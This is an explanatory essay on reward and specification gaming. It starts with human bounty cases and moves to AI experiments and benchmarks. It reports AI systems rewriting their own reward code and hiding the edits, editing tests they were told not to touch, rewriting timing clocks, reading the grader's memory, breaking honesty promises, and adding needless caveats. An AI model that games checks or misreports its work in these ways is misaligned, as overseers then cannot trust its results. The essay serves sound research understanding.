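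A developer can meet a weekly-use goal with one pointless request, but a ranking keeps rewarding further use because colleagues can always use more. Even if nobody gamed it, the ranking would mislead managers, since a developer who solves a problem with 10,000 tokens ranks below one who needs 100,000 for the same problem. The employees' accounts are good evidence that gaming happened, but finding out how much of the total token use it made up would require judging which tasks were useful.

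A third method is to deliver the evidence without the thing it is supposed to prove. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid one cent for each dead rat, with the tail as proof. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. Catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats into the sewers, where they could breed. In 2007 and 2008 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, paid hunters $40 for the tail of each feral pig. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors for less and sold them to the Army.

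People can also move into a category that the rule does not cover. In 2021 the US Congress required food companies to take strict precautions to keep traces of sesame, a potential allergen, out of foods not meant to contain it. Many companies found it simpler and cheaper to add sesame to the recipe and list it on the label. Because the labels were accurate, allergic shoppers were no more likely to eat sesame by accident, but they had fewer foods to choose from. In a less certain case from Bristol in 2017, the owners of a historic building destroyed a 400-year-old ceiling the day before officials were due to inspect it, allegedly to stop them from giving the building legal protection.

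Collections of perverse incentives also include plain crimes. In one entry, a doctor near Detroit who was paid by treatment profited by giving patients cancer treatment they did not need and billing their insurers for it. The doctor was sentenced to 45 years in prison in 2015.

### The cobra bounty

The most famous example of people producing something just to collect the reward for it has the weakest evidence. In the usual version, the British rulers of India offered a reward for dead cobras in Delhi, and people bred cobras to collect it. When the government found out and cancelled the reward, the breeders released their snakes, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in 2001.

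Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024) pointed out how little evidence supports the cobra story. For *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* (2025), the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, later looked for the original records in newspapers from 1868 to 1894, an 1887 naturalists' journal and government files in the National Archives of India.

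The snake bounties were real. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province in southern India, began paying two annas, or threepence, for every venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. Payments for the full year came to £15,728, or about 1.26 million snakes at threepence each. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras.

That September, a British newspaper reported an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money. It doubted the claim in the same sentence, because the province had so much wild scrub that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited. The rumour spread anyway. In 1877 the government of Bombay argued, without citing a case, that a higher reward would simply "put a premium on breeding them". Mark Twain joked in his autobiography that a bounty was the best way to increase the number of snakes in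 India.

Bombay's government asked the local natural history society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. The society's secretary replied in 1887 that this was "highly improbable" and that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. He thought the rumour came from people who picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, in case the young were venomous and earned a reward. The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution.

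It also relies on Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office, who wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because snakes take so long to grow. This is weaker evidence because the egg collectors evidently expected to be paid for hatchlings, so a breeder would not have had to raise snakes to full size. The society argues that Fayrer is a good witness because he supported bounties, but that support gave him a motive to dismiss an objection to them. The naturalists' observation that cobras did not breed in captivity is more convincing.

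The cobra effect requires breeding on a scale large enough to change the number of wild snakes, and there is no known record of that. Without the breeders, there would have been no snakes to release when the reward ended. An unsuccessful search for records cannot prove that no villager ever bred a cobra.

The Hanoi case has firmer support, because the officials who ran the bounty saw live rats without tails. Such a rat is physical evidence that someone collected the reward without killing it, but it doesn't show whether the catcher wanted the rat to breed or just didn't bother to kill it.

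The Fort Benning case is even better documented. The number of feral pigs rose while the Army was paying for tails, and a detailed study of the scheme found that the rise was mainly due to effects other than trade in bought tails, the obvious explanation. Hunters had put out food to attract the pigs, and the better-fed pigs had more young, more of which survived. Hunters also preferred to shoot large males as trophies, which hardly slows a population's growth because each remaining male can father many litters. The bounty would therefore have failed even if every hunter had been honest.

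### The AI system that stopped every train

The AI version of the railway story is as hard to trace as the cobra story. A July 2025 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog credits only "a team of researchers" with asking an AI system for a railway that minimised the risk of collisions. The post, by the finance professor Wei Jiang, summarises a chapter that Jiang wrote with three colleagues for the book *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. *Corporate finance and governance with artificial intelligence* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025), as the chapter is called, attributes the experiment to academics at the University of Oxford. Its footnote cites an article in The Telegraph of 7 January 2024 and no scientific paper.

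Searches have found no Oxford study that fits the description, so the anecdote has no known experiment behind it. Somebody may have run one without publishing it, or an academic may have offered the idea to a journalist as a hypothetical.

The two versions describe different tasks. In the chapter, the researchers ask for a network in which trains do not crash. A halted railway meets that request, but so does any timetable that runs without a crash, so the score does not favour halting. In the blog's version, the system must minimise risk. Every moving train carries some risk, so halting them all is the single best answer. To learn from the case, a reader would need to know which score the researchers used, and neither version gives it.

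The same chapter presents a hypothetical as if it had happened. It describes a "thought piece" about an AI system that controls the cooling of Google's data centres. Google did report a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling, and the chapter cites the company's post. But a few sentences later the chapter states, in the past tense and without a source, that the system dimmed the lights to save energy, making the building less safe for staff. Its account of trading systems is better supported. It cites simulation studies in which programs trained to maximise profit learned to place orders and immediately cancel them, which moved prices in their favour.

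An older AI anecdote has been investigated more thoroughly. In it, researchers train a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, then discover that it has learned to recognise the weather. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, collected versions going back to 1992 for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they contradict each other. In some the tanks appear on sunny days, in others on cloudy days, and in one the giveaway is the angle of the shadows. In the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, it is that two rolls of film were developed differently. Branwen and several others searched for more than five years without finding an original source. The most likely origin is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about whether such a thing might have happened.

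Branwen also found a real experiment that changed in the retelling. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to test whether people would notice the fault. By the next year a writer had described it as a network that went wrong by itself. Branwen believes that networks do learn such shortcuts, and recommends illustrating them with documented cases.

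### Krakovna's list

Branwen also supplied many entries for the best-known collection of documented cases in AI, which Victoria Krakovna introduced in her 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She merged several existing lists, kept by Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and invited readers to submit more through a form. An entry has to be clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. By April 2020 the collection had around 60 examples.

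The entries below come from the selection that Mind Matters (2018) quoted and from the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues.

| Year | What the system was supposed to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Evolve virtual creatures that move fast | Evolved very tall creatures that gained speed by falling over |
| 1998 | Land an aircraft | Created forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero, for a perfect score |
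| 2017 | Grasp an object while a person judged it on camera | Hovered the hand between the camera and the object |
| 2018 | Slide a block to a target position on a table | Moved the table |
| 2019 | Walk | Hooked its legs together and slid along the ground |

Two famous entries have fuller descriptions. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward function, assuming it would reflect finishing the race.

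The program found a lagoon where it could steer in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. This is manufacturing in the same sense as with the HFC-23 credits, except that the game supplied the new targets automatically.

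Even this case changes slightly in the retelling. Krakovna and colleagues present the points as a shaping reward, a small extra reward that trainers add to guide a system towards a distant goal. According to OpenAI, the points were part of the game, which the company hadn't designed. The mistake was to adopt someone else's score without checking what it rewarded, much as a ministry might pay a railway according to a punctuality figure that the industry had drawn up for another purpose.

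In the Lego task, which Popov and colleagues reported in 2017, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block, so it could not earn anything by holding the block in the air. If each block is 3 cm tall, the red block's bottom face is at 0 cm when the block stands upright on the table and at 3 cm when it is stacked on the blue one. The bottom face is also at 3 cm when the red block lies upside down on the table. Flipping the block therefore earned the same reward as stacking it and was much easier, so the arm flipped it.

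Krakovna and colleagues suggest two more conditions: the top face must be above the bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Each closes a gap that is obvious once someone has seen the arm exploit it. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped its boat from going in circles. The hand that hovered in front of the camera shows a limit to that approach, because it learned to fool the person whose judgement determined its reward.

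Krakovna and colleagues argue that the aircraft and the sliding robot are relevant to real systems, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. In their view, the designers' mistake was to assume that the simulator's physics was correct, and designers of real systems make false assumptions too. A program that manages traffic might, for example, exploit a software fault in the road network that nobody had thought to rule out.

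All these cases come from older systems that researchers built for a single game or simulated task. Cases involving language models, which are used for many kinds of work, need separate evidence.

### What a list leaves out

A collection like Krakovna's is good evidence of the range of ways to game a measure. One well-documented example is enough to prove that a particular trick is possible, and a designer can check a new reward function against each example. The designer might ask whether the score would count a flipped block as a stacked one, or whether the system can create more of what earns points. The story of people breeding cobras for a bounty could prompt the second question even though it seems nobody did so, but only a documented case can show that the danger is real.

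The list cannot show how often gaming happens, because nobody submits the systems that did what their designers wanted. The same 60 examples would mean that one in ten systems gamed its reward if researchers had trained 600 by April 2020, or one in a thousand if they had trained 60,000.

Other omissions make gaming look rarer. A researcher who sees a robot flipping blocks in the first hour of training may correct the reward and never mention it. Krakovna's requirement that entries be clear hacks also excludes systems that neglected the intended outcome only a little, as the Chinese workers did when they made a few more defective clocks. And people are more likely to notice a burning boat going in circles than a system whose gaming looks like success. The true rate could therefore be well above or well below what a reader would guess from the list.

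Krakovna and colleagues also point out that finding a loophole can be a sign of ability, though the examples tend to read as a list of failures. Researchers who use a video game to compare learning algorithms want to know which one scores highest, so a program that finds an unexpected route to a high score has done well. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which surprised experts with an inventive move in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was welcome because winning was exactly what the program's designers wanted.

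This argument fits some entries better than others. The boat had to learn when the targets would reappear, and its score beat those of human players. The robot arm found a way to avoid the harder skill it was supposed to learn, and a less capable system might have found the same trick by chance. A growing list could therefore mean that systems are becoming more capable, that designers are writing worse rewards, or that more people are sending in examples. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to give the same flawed reward to systems of different ability and count how many exploit it.

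## Experiments that train AI systems on a flawed reward

Researchers write a reward function with a known flaw, train AI systems on it, and measure what they actually want with a second score. They mostly use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error.

### How a reward becomes behaviour

*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) illustrates the method with a simulated creature that learns to steer towards light. Three numbers determine its behaviour. Two set how strongly its eyes drive its flippers, and the third sets its speed in the dark. Before each attempt, the training program changes the numbers slightly at random. It then shifts them in the direction of that change if the creature found more light than on earlier attempts, and in the opposite direction if it found less. After many attempts, the creature steers towards the light without having been told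 how.

With the fine for late trains, the same procedure would train a dispatching program to cancel them. Suppose the program starts with a 1% chance of cancelling any late train, and its reward doesn't include passengers' delay. Running the train loses £600 and cancelling it loses nothing, so whenever the program happens to cancel, the result is better than usual and training raises the chance of cancelling. Eventually it cancels nearly every late train.

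The program has to cancel a train before training can reinforce cancelling. If it has a 1% chance of cancelling each late train, there is a 37% chance that it cancels none of the first 100, but almost no chance that it cancels none of the first 1,000. A system that trains for longer, or tries a wider range of actions, is therefore more likely to find a loophole.

Companies train language models in much the same way, but with billions of adjustable numbers instead of three. The reward may come from a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and whatever does the scoring is called the grader.

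### Cars that wait on the slip road

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained systems of different ability on the same flawed rewards. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to join a motorway from a slip road. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Systems with small neural networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Systems with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road so that the motorway traffic never had to slow down. Most of the traffic was on the motorway, so average speed rose even though the cars on the slip road did not move.

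Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one more wants to join. If it joins, the others slow from 30 metres a second to 27 and it drives at 20, so the average speed is 26.7. If it stops, the average speed is 28.6. Over a 3 km trip, the average journey takes 113 seconds if the car joins. If it stops and is still waiting after 15 minutes, the average is already 138 seconds and rising. Average speed doesn't reflect this wait because a stopped car counts as zero however long it has been there, just as the fine was the same for a train 5 minutes late and one 50 minutes late.

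True performance fell under five of the nine rewards as systems became more capable. Under four of them it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. A researcher who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen a reasonable measure working well, with no warning of the drop. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detector that compares each new system's behaviour with that of a system people already trust.

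Their results also suggest that rewarding the wrong quantity is worse than giving the right quantities the wrong weights. Four of the rewards had the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. Another four replaced something the researchers wanted with a different quantity, such as speed for commuting time, and three of these did harm. The ninth measured traffic only near the junction, and it did harm too. These are small numbers, but they fit Baker's model, in which a wrong weight often leaves the measure pointing in roughly the right direction. The harm occurred even though the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases.

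Pan and colleagues found that a larger network imposed COVID restrictions earlier than a smaller one and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. They judged its policy worse than the smaller network's because their true reward included the political cost of restricting people before there were many visible cases. Someone who gave that cost less weight might prefer the larger network's policy.

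Greater ability did not always lower the true reward. In the game Riverraid, one flawed reward encouraged systems to keep the plane alive while firing as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards went up. But some systems found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and kept it alive there.

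The experiments varied training time and precision of control as well as model size. Under another Riverraid reward, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training improved true performance at first and then reduced it. In the traffic task, finer control over the cars' acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one.

The experiment kept the reward fixed while ability changed, so it shows the effect of ability on gaming, which a list of anecdotes cannot do. Pan and colleagues chose the nine flaws themselves, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how many ordinary reward functions would fail.

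### How far to push a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much language models got worse as they were optimised harder for a reward. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

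They pushed in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of the KL, true quality R followed

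best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The quality of the original model's answers counts as zero. In the best-of-n formula, α is how fast quality rises at the start and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at distance d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

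For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula can be calculated for any number of answers. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the best of 60,000 answers is about as good as the best of four. The reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

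Gao and colleagues arrived at the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the results well, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve to them afterwards would have been. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Simple random noise in the reward model's score can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the score were true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves with the same spread. A gain of 2 in the score would then mean an average gain of 1 in quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

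Larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable systems do worse, but the two studies varied different things. In the traffic task, a larger network could carry out a manoeuvre that a small one never found, whereas both language models here could already write a wide range of answers.

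As a safeguard, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the system moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this did not help much. At any given distance from the starting point, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty did no more than stopping training earlier would have. They warned that this result could depend on their settings.

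The experiment replaced human judges, who change their minds and disagree with each other, with a gold model that always gave the same verdict. The gold model had the same basic design as the models trained to imitate it, so they may have shared blind spots that people would have noticed. If so, the real decline could come sooner.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a simpler quadratic curve. The judge was again an AI model, GPT-4. A correction to keep the models from writing ever longer answers did not stop the decline and may have worsened it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and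 colleagues never found a clean law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, which a developer would need to decide how many comparisons to pay for.

### Trains that never enter the map

Flatland, which grew out of work at the Swiss Federal Railways, is a simplified railway on a grid where people train programs to schedule trains. Its reward had the same flaw as the fine for late trains. In the competition forum thread *rewards function calculation bug*, an entrant reported that a train incurred no penalty until it entered the map. A program could therefore get a better score by never starting some trains.

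Suppose each of ten trains takes 20 steps to reach its destination, with a penalty of one point per step. If all ten run, the total penalty is 200 points. If three are held back, it falls to 140, or less if the other seven then meet fewer trains on the way.

The organisers replied that they had noticed this while training their own agents, and suggested that entrants add a penalty for waiting trains. The entrant pointed out that the same function seemed to calculate the competition score, so entrants adding their own penalty would not help. The organisers then agreed to change the schedules so that every train was due to leave at the start, and any delay in leaving would count against it. The thread doesn't show that any program had learned to hold trains back, only that doing so would have been rewarded.

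Flatland now charges for trains that never run. According to AIcrowd's *Flatland Environment*, the documentation for version 3, a train that arrives on time costs nothing and a late one costs its delay. A train that has not departed by the end counts as cancelled, and costs

cancellation factor × (shortest travel time + buffer)

In Flatland Association's *flatland.envs.rewards module*, the default factor is 1 and the default buffer is 0. The penalty for cancelling a train with a 30-step journey is therefore 30, which is less than the penalty for running it if it would arrive more than 30 steps late. A buffer of 20 would raise that threshold to 50 steps.

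British rail contracts use the same remedy, a fixed number of minutes for each cancelled train, and it has the same weakness. The penalty should depend on how long passengers wait for the next train, but Flatland bases it on the length of the journey. On the imaginary hourly line, cancelling a 15-minute shuttle would therefore bring a much smaller penalty than cancelling a two-hour express, although passengers of both would wait an hour.

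The default settings also deduct 1 point for missing an intermediate stop and have a factor of 0.2 for arriving late. If that factor applies to each step of delay, as its name suggests, a train more than 5 steps late loses fewer points by skipping the stop, which is what Melbourne's late trains did.

### Whether gaming spreads

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI systems trained on a flawed reward function learn to cheat in general. Such systems would be harder to correct than the flaw itself, which a programmer can fix.

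*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward, which they had never done during training.

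The model trained on flawed rewards rewrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote the reward in 100,000 trials. The behaviour was rare, at about one in 730 trials, but at that rate the helpful-only model would have been expected to do it about 137 times, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

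Retraining the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering substantially but did not eliminate it. General harmlessness training made no significant difference. Anthropic's researchers drew no conclusion about the models then in public use, because they had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private space to plan in.

In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues found a much broader kind of spread when they trained a model to write computer code with security holes, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including advising a bored user to try random expired medicines. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that found a similar effect from reward hacking itself,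 in which models trained on open cheating misbehaved more on unfamiliar prompts.

One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed. Evans and colleagues' experiments show why this might work. When the user explained that the insecure code was for a cybersecurity class, the model learned something different from the same code, and could write it without becoming malicious in other contexts.

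Suppose the government told its train operator in advance that it wanted late trains cancelled. The operator would cancel just as many trains and passengers would wait just as long, but its managers would be following instructions, so they would have less reason to conclude that rules are there to get round. Inoculation prompting likewise leaves the flawed reward in place but limits what else the system learns from it. Højmark and colleagues describe the protection as partial and cite later work in which the method still had unwanted effects.

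The largest of these experiments, from August 2026, found that misaligned behaviour spread less widely. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own production environments (the tasks and graders the company uses to train models) in which they knew systems could cheat. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no harmful act would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

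According to Astral Codex Ten, the model refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It complied with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

The commentators have several explanations for the difference from Evans and colleagues' result. Astral Codex Ten suggests that cheating a grader in training may resemble writing bad code for a class, where the exercise itself excuses the bad code. The blogger Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes, such as an annoying writing style, from plans with many steps, and thinks that only reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use. John Schulman, one of the researchers who measured overoptimisation in 2022, distinguishes automatic graders, which a system can hack outright, from looser judgements, which it can only influence through flattery. All three explanations came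 after the result, and they would lead to different predictions about a system that plans at length for a human judge.

The narrower spread is reassuring for conversations but less so for work, because much of what companies now ask AI systems to do comes with something that resembles a grader, such as a test suite or a sales target. Qi and colleagues concluded that frequent reward hacking in training can lead a model to take long sequences of harmful actions to complete a task.

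### Whose wishes a model follows

When a grader rewards the right thing, a system that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to tell the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

The researchers chose harmless differences in programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a more compact expression. They then generated thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader preferred the compact form and users preferred loops. A second copy trained on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If the first wrote the compact form 70% of the time and the second 30%, the 40-point gap would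 measure how far the model followed the grader's preferences over the users'.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might recognise that as a test. The documents had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too. A model that copied the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please users.

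To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while their preferences between the other parties changed little. The size of the trend varied across tasks.

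A harder test concerned honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of promises broken | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

When the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty, the early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high, and the late version's were 68 times as high. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary test with such a grader would have made it look like an improvement.

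Deliberately training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, and a version trained to game its tests shifted by 86 points.

The method has limits. The documents for different parties could differ in ways the researchers did not think of. The models did not always recall what they had learned from the documents, and the tasks were almost all programming, where grading is most obvious. The models also lacked safety training, and OpenAI does not release models in that state.

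*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not reproduce the effect. Training on verifiable rewards therefore does not always produce reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including who trained them and on what, so one failed replication cannot show which difference explains why the effect was absent.

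The variety of the training tasks is one candidate. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it starts out very rare. A trick that suits one task is reinforced only when that task comes up, whereas the habit of working out what the grader rewards is reinforced on every task.

Suppose each task has its own trick, which starts with a weight of 5, and the general habit starts with a weight of 1. Each training step raises the weight of whatever it rewards by 2%, and training lasts 100 steps. With a single task, the trick and the habit both grow about sevenfold, to 36 and 7.2. If ten tasks share the same 100 steps, each trick gets only 10 steps and reaches 6.1, while the habit still gets all 100 and reaches 7.2, so it now outweighs each trick.

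*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, turns this kind of argument into a general framework. Its Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on actual training runs. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

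Developers can usually remove a narrow trick by training a system on many tasks. A system that has learned to flip blocks, for example, fails when the task changes, so it loses the habit. Varied training doesn't remove the habit of looking for the grader, because that works on every task.

### From chosen flaws to ordinary training

In most of these experiments the researchers chose the flawed reward, which makes it easier to say what caused the behaviour that followed than in ordinary training, where nobody knows in advance how many flaws there are. Pan and colleagues kept the reward the same and varied the systems' ability, while Anthropic compared its tampering model with one that had not been trained on the gameable tasks. The cause of the o3 result is harder to trace, because Højmark and colleagues used versions saved from an existing training run and planted only the beliefs about the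 grader. They can show that those beliefs changed what the model did, but not what in the training made later versions more responsive to them.

Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month, reviewed all the environments and found some kind of problem in more than 10%. Human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms.

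Not every problem in an environment lets a system cheat, so the share of environments that reward gaming must be smaller than the share with problems. Qi and colleagues trained their model on environments they had picked because systems could cheat in them. The sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found are a reason not to assume that a tenth of the flaws does a tenth of the harm. Qi and colleagues' experiment also doesn't rule out that a small number of flaws does no lasting harm.

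Flawed rewards have also affected an ordinary training run. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing comments to a supposed reviewer in tasks that had none. It had also learned to add excessive caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment. Nobody had introduced the flaw on purpose, and staff caught it because the behaviour was noticeably odd.

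Developers also train models to behave well, which the experiments on cheating mostly leave out. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI mixed a small share of conversations rewarding truthfulness, fairness and similar traits into a model's usual training. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered deception and reward hacking among other things. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking. The number of improved tests doesn't show how large the improvements were, but the results suggest that good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread beyond the situations a model was trained on.

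The net effect in a finished model therefore depends on both kinds of training. Xataka reports that Anthropic tested its production models in the simulations where Qi and colleagues' model had attacked other systems and tampered with its reward, and that the production models did neither.

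## How often finished AI models game the tasks they are given

A finished AI model may cheat on tasks out of habits it acquired in training, even though its users give it no reward. To measure how often this happens, researchers give a model a task that a computer can score, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and count the runs in which the model raised its score without doing the task.

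METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks are small research projects, such as making a program run faster, that are scored automatically. On a larger set of software tasks, o3 gamed the score in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). METR suggested that the rates might differ because RE-Bench let the model read the scoring code.

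When asked to speed up a program, o3 rewrote the clock that timed it, so the program looked fast whatever its real speed. In another run, it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and submitted it. Tampering with a railway's clocks would be false recording, which AI researchers usually count as reward hacking too.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether a solution like these was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. So o3 probably didn't cheat because of ignorance about what the user wanted. But its answers to a direct question don't show that it considered the user's wishes while it was working.

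### Tests that no honest program can pass

Finding this sort of cheating usually means reading the runs by hand or trusting another AI model to spot it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the problem by using tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The researchers took two existing collections, one of short programming puzzles and one of faults in real software projects, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A model can pass by adding a line that treats 7 as a special case. The researchers told models to put the instructions first and not to change the tests, so a model that follows both instructions scores zero.

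In one version, the researchers changed a single expected answer. GPT-5 then cheated on 76% of the real-project tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles. In the other version, they kept the correct test and added a second one that demanded a different answer. On real projects, GPT-5 then cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

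Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally cheat more, but among the Claude models they tested, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models improved less.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. The strictest were to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code to fit it. The table gives cheating rates on the version of the tasks with contradictory tests.

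| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Puzzles, strictest instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Real projects, strictest instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Real projects, strictest instructions and a way to stop | 9% | 12% |

The 92% is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a model told to pass all the tests can reasonably treat passing them as part of the job. The 54% is harder to excuse, though the set-up contributed to it. The researchers instructed the model to stop, but their program sent each failure back and waited for another attempt. When they let models end the task by asking for human intervention, most of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 disappeared, while Opus 4.1's cheating fell much less.

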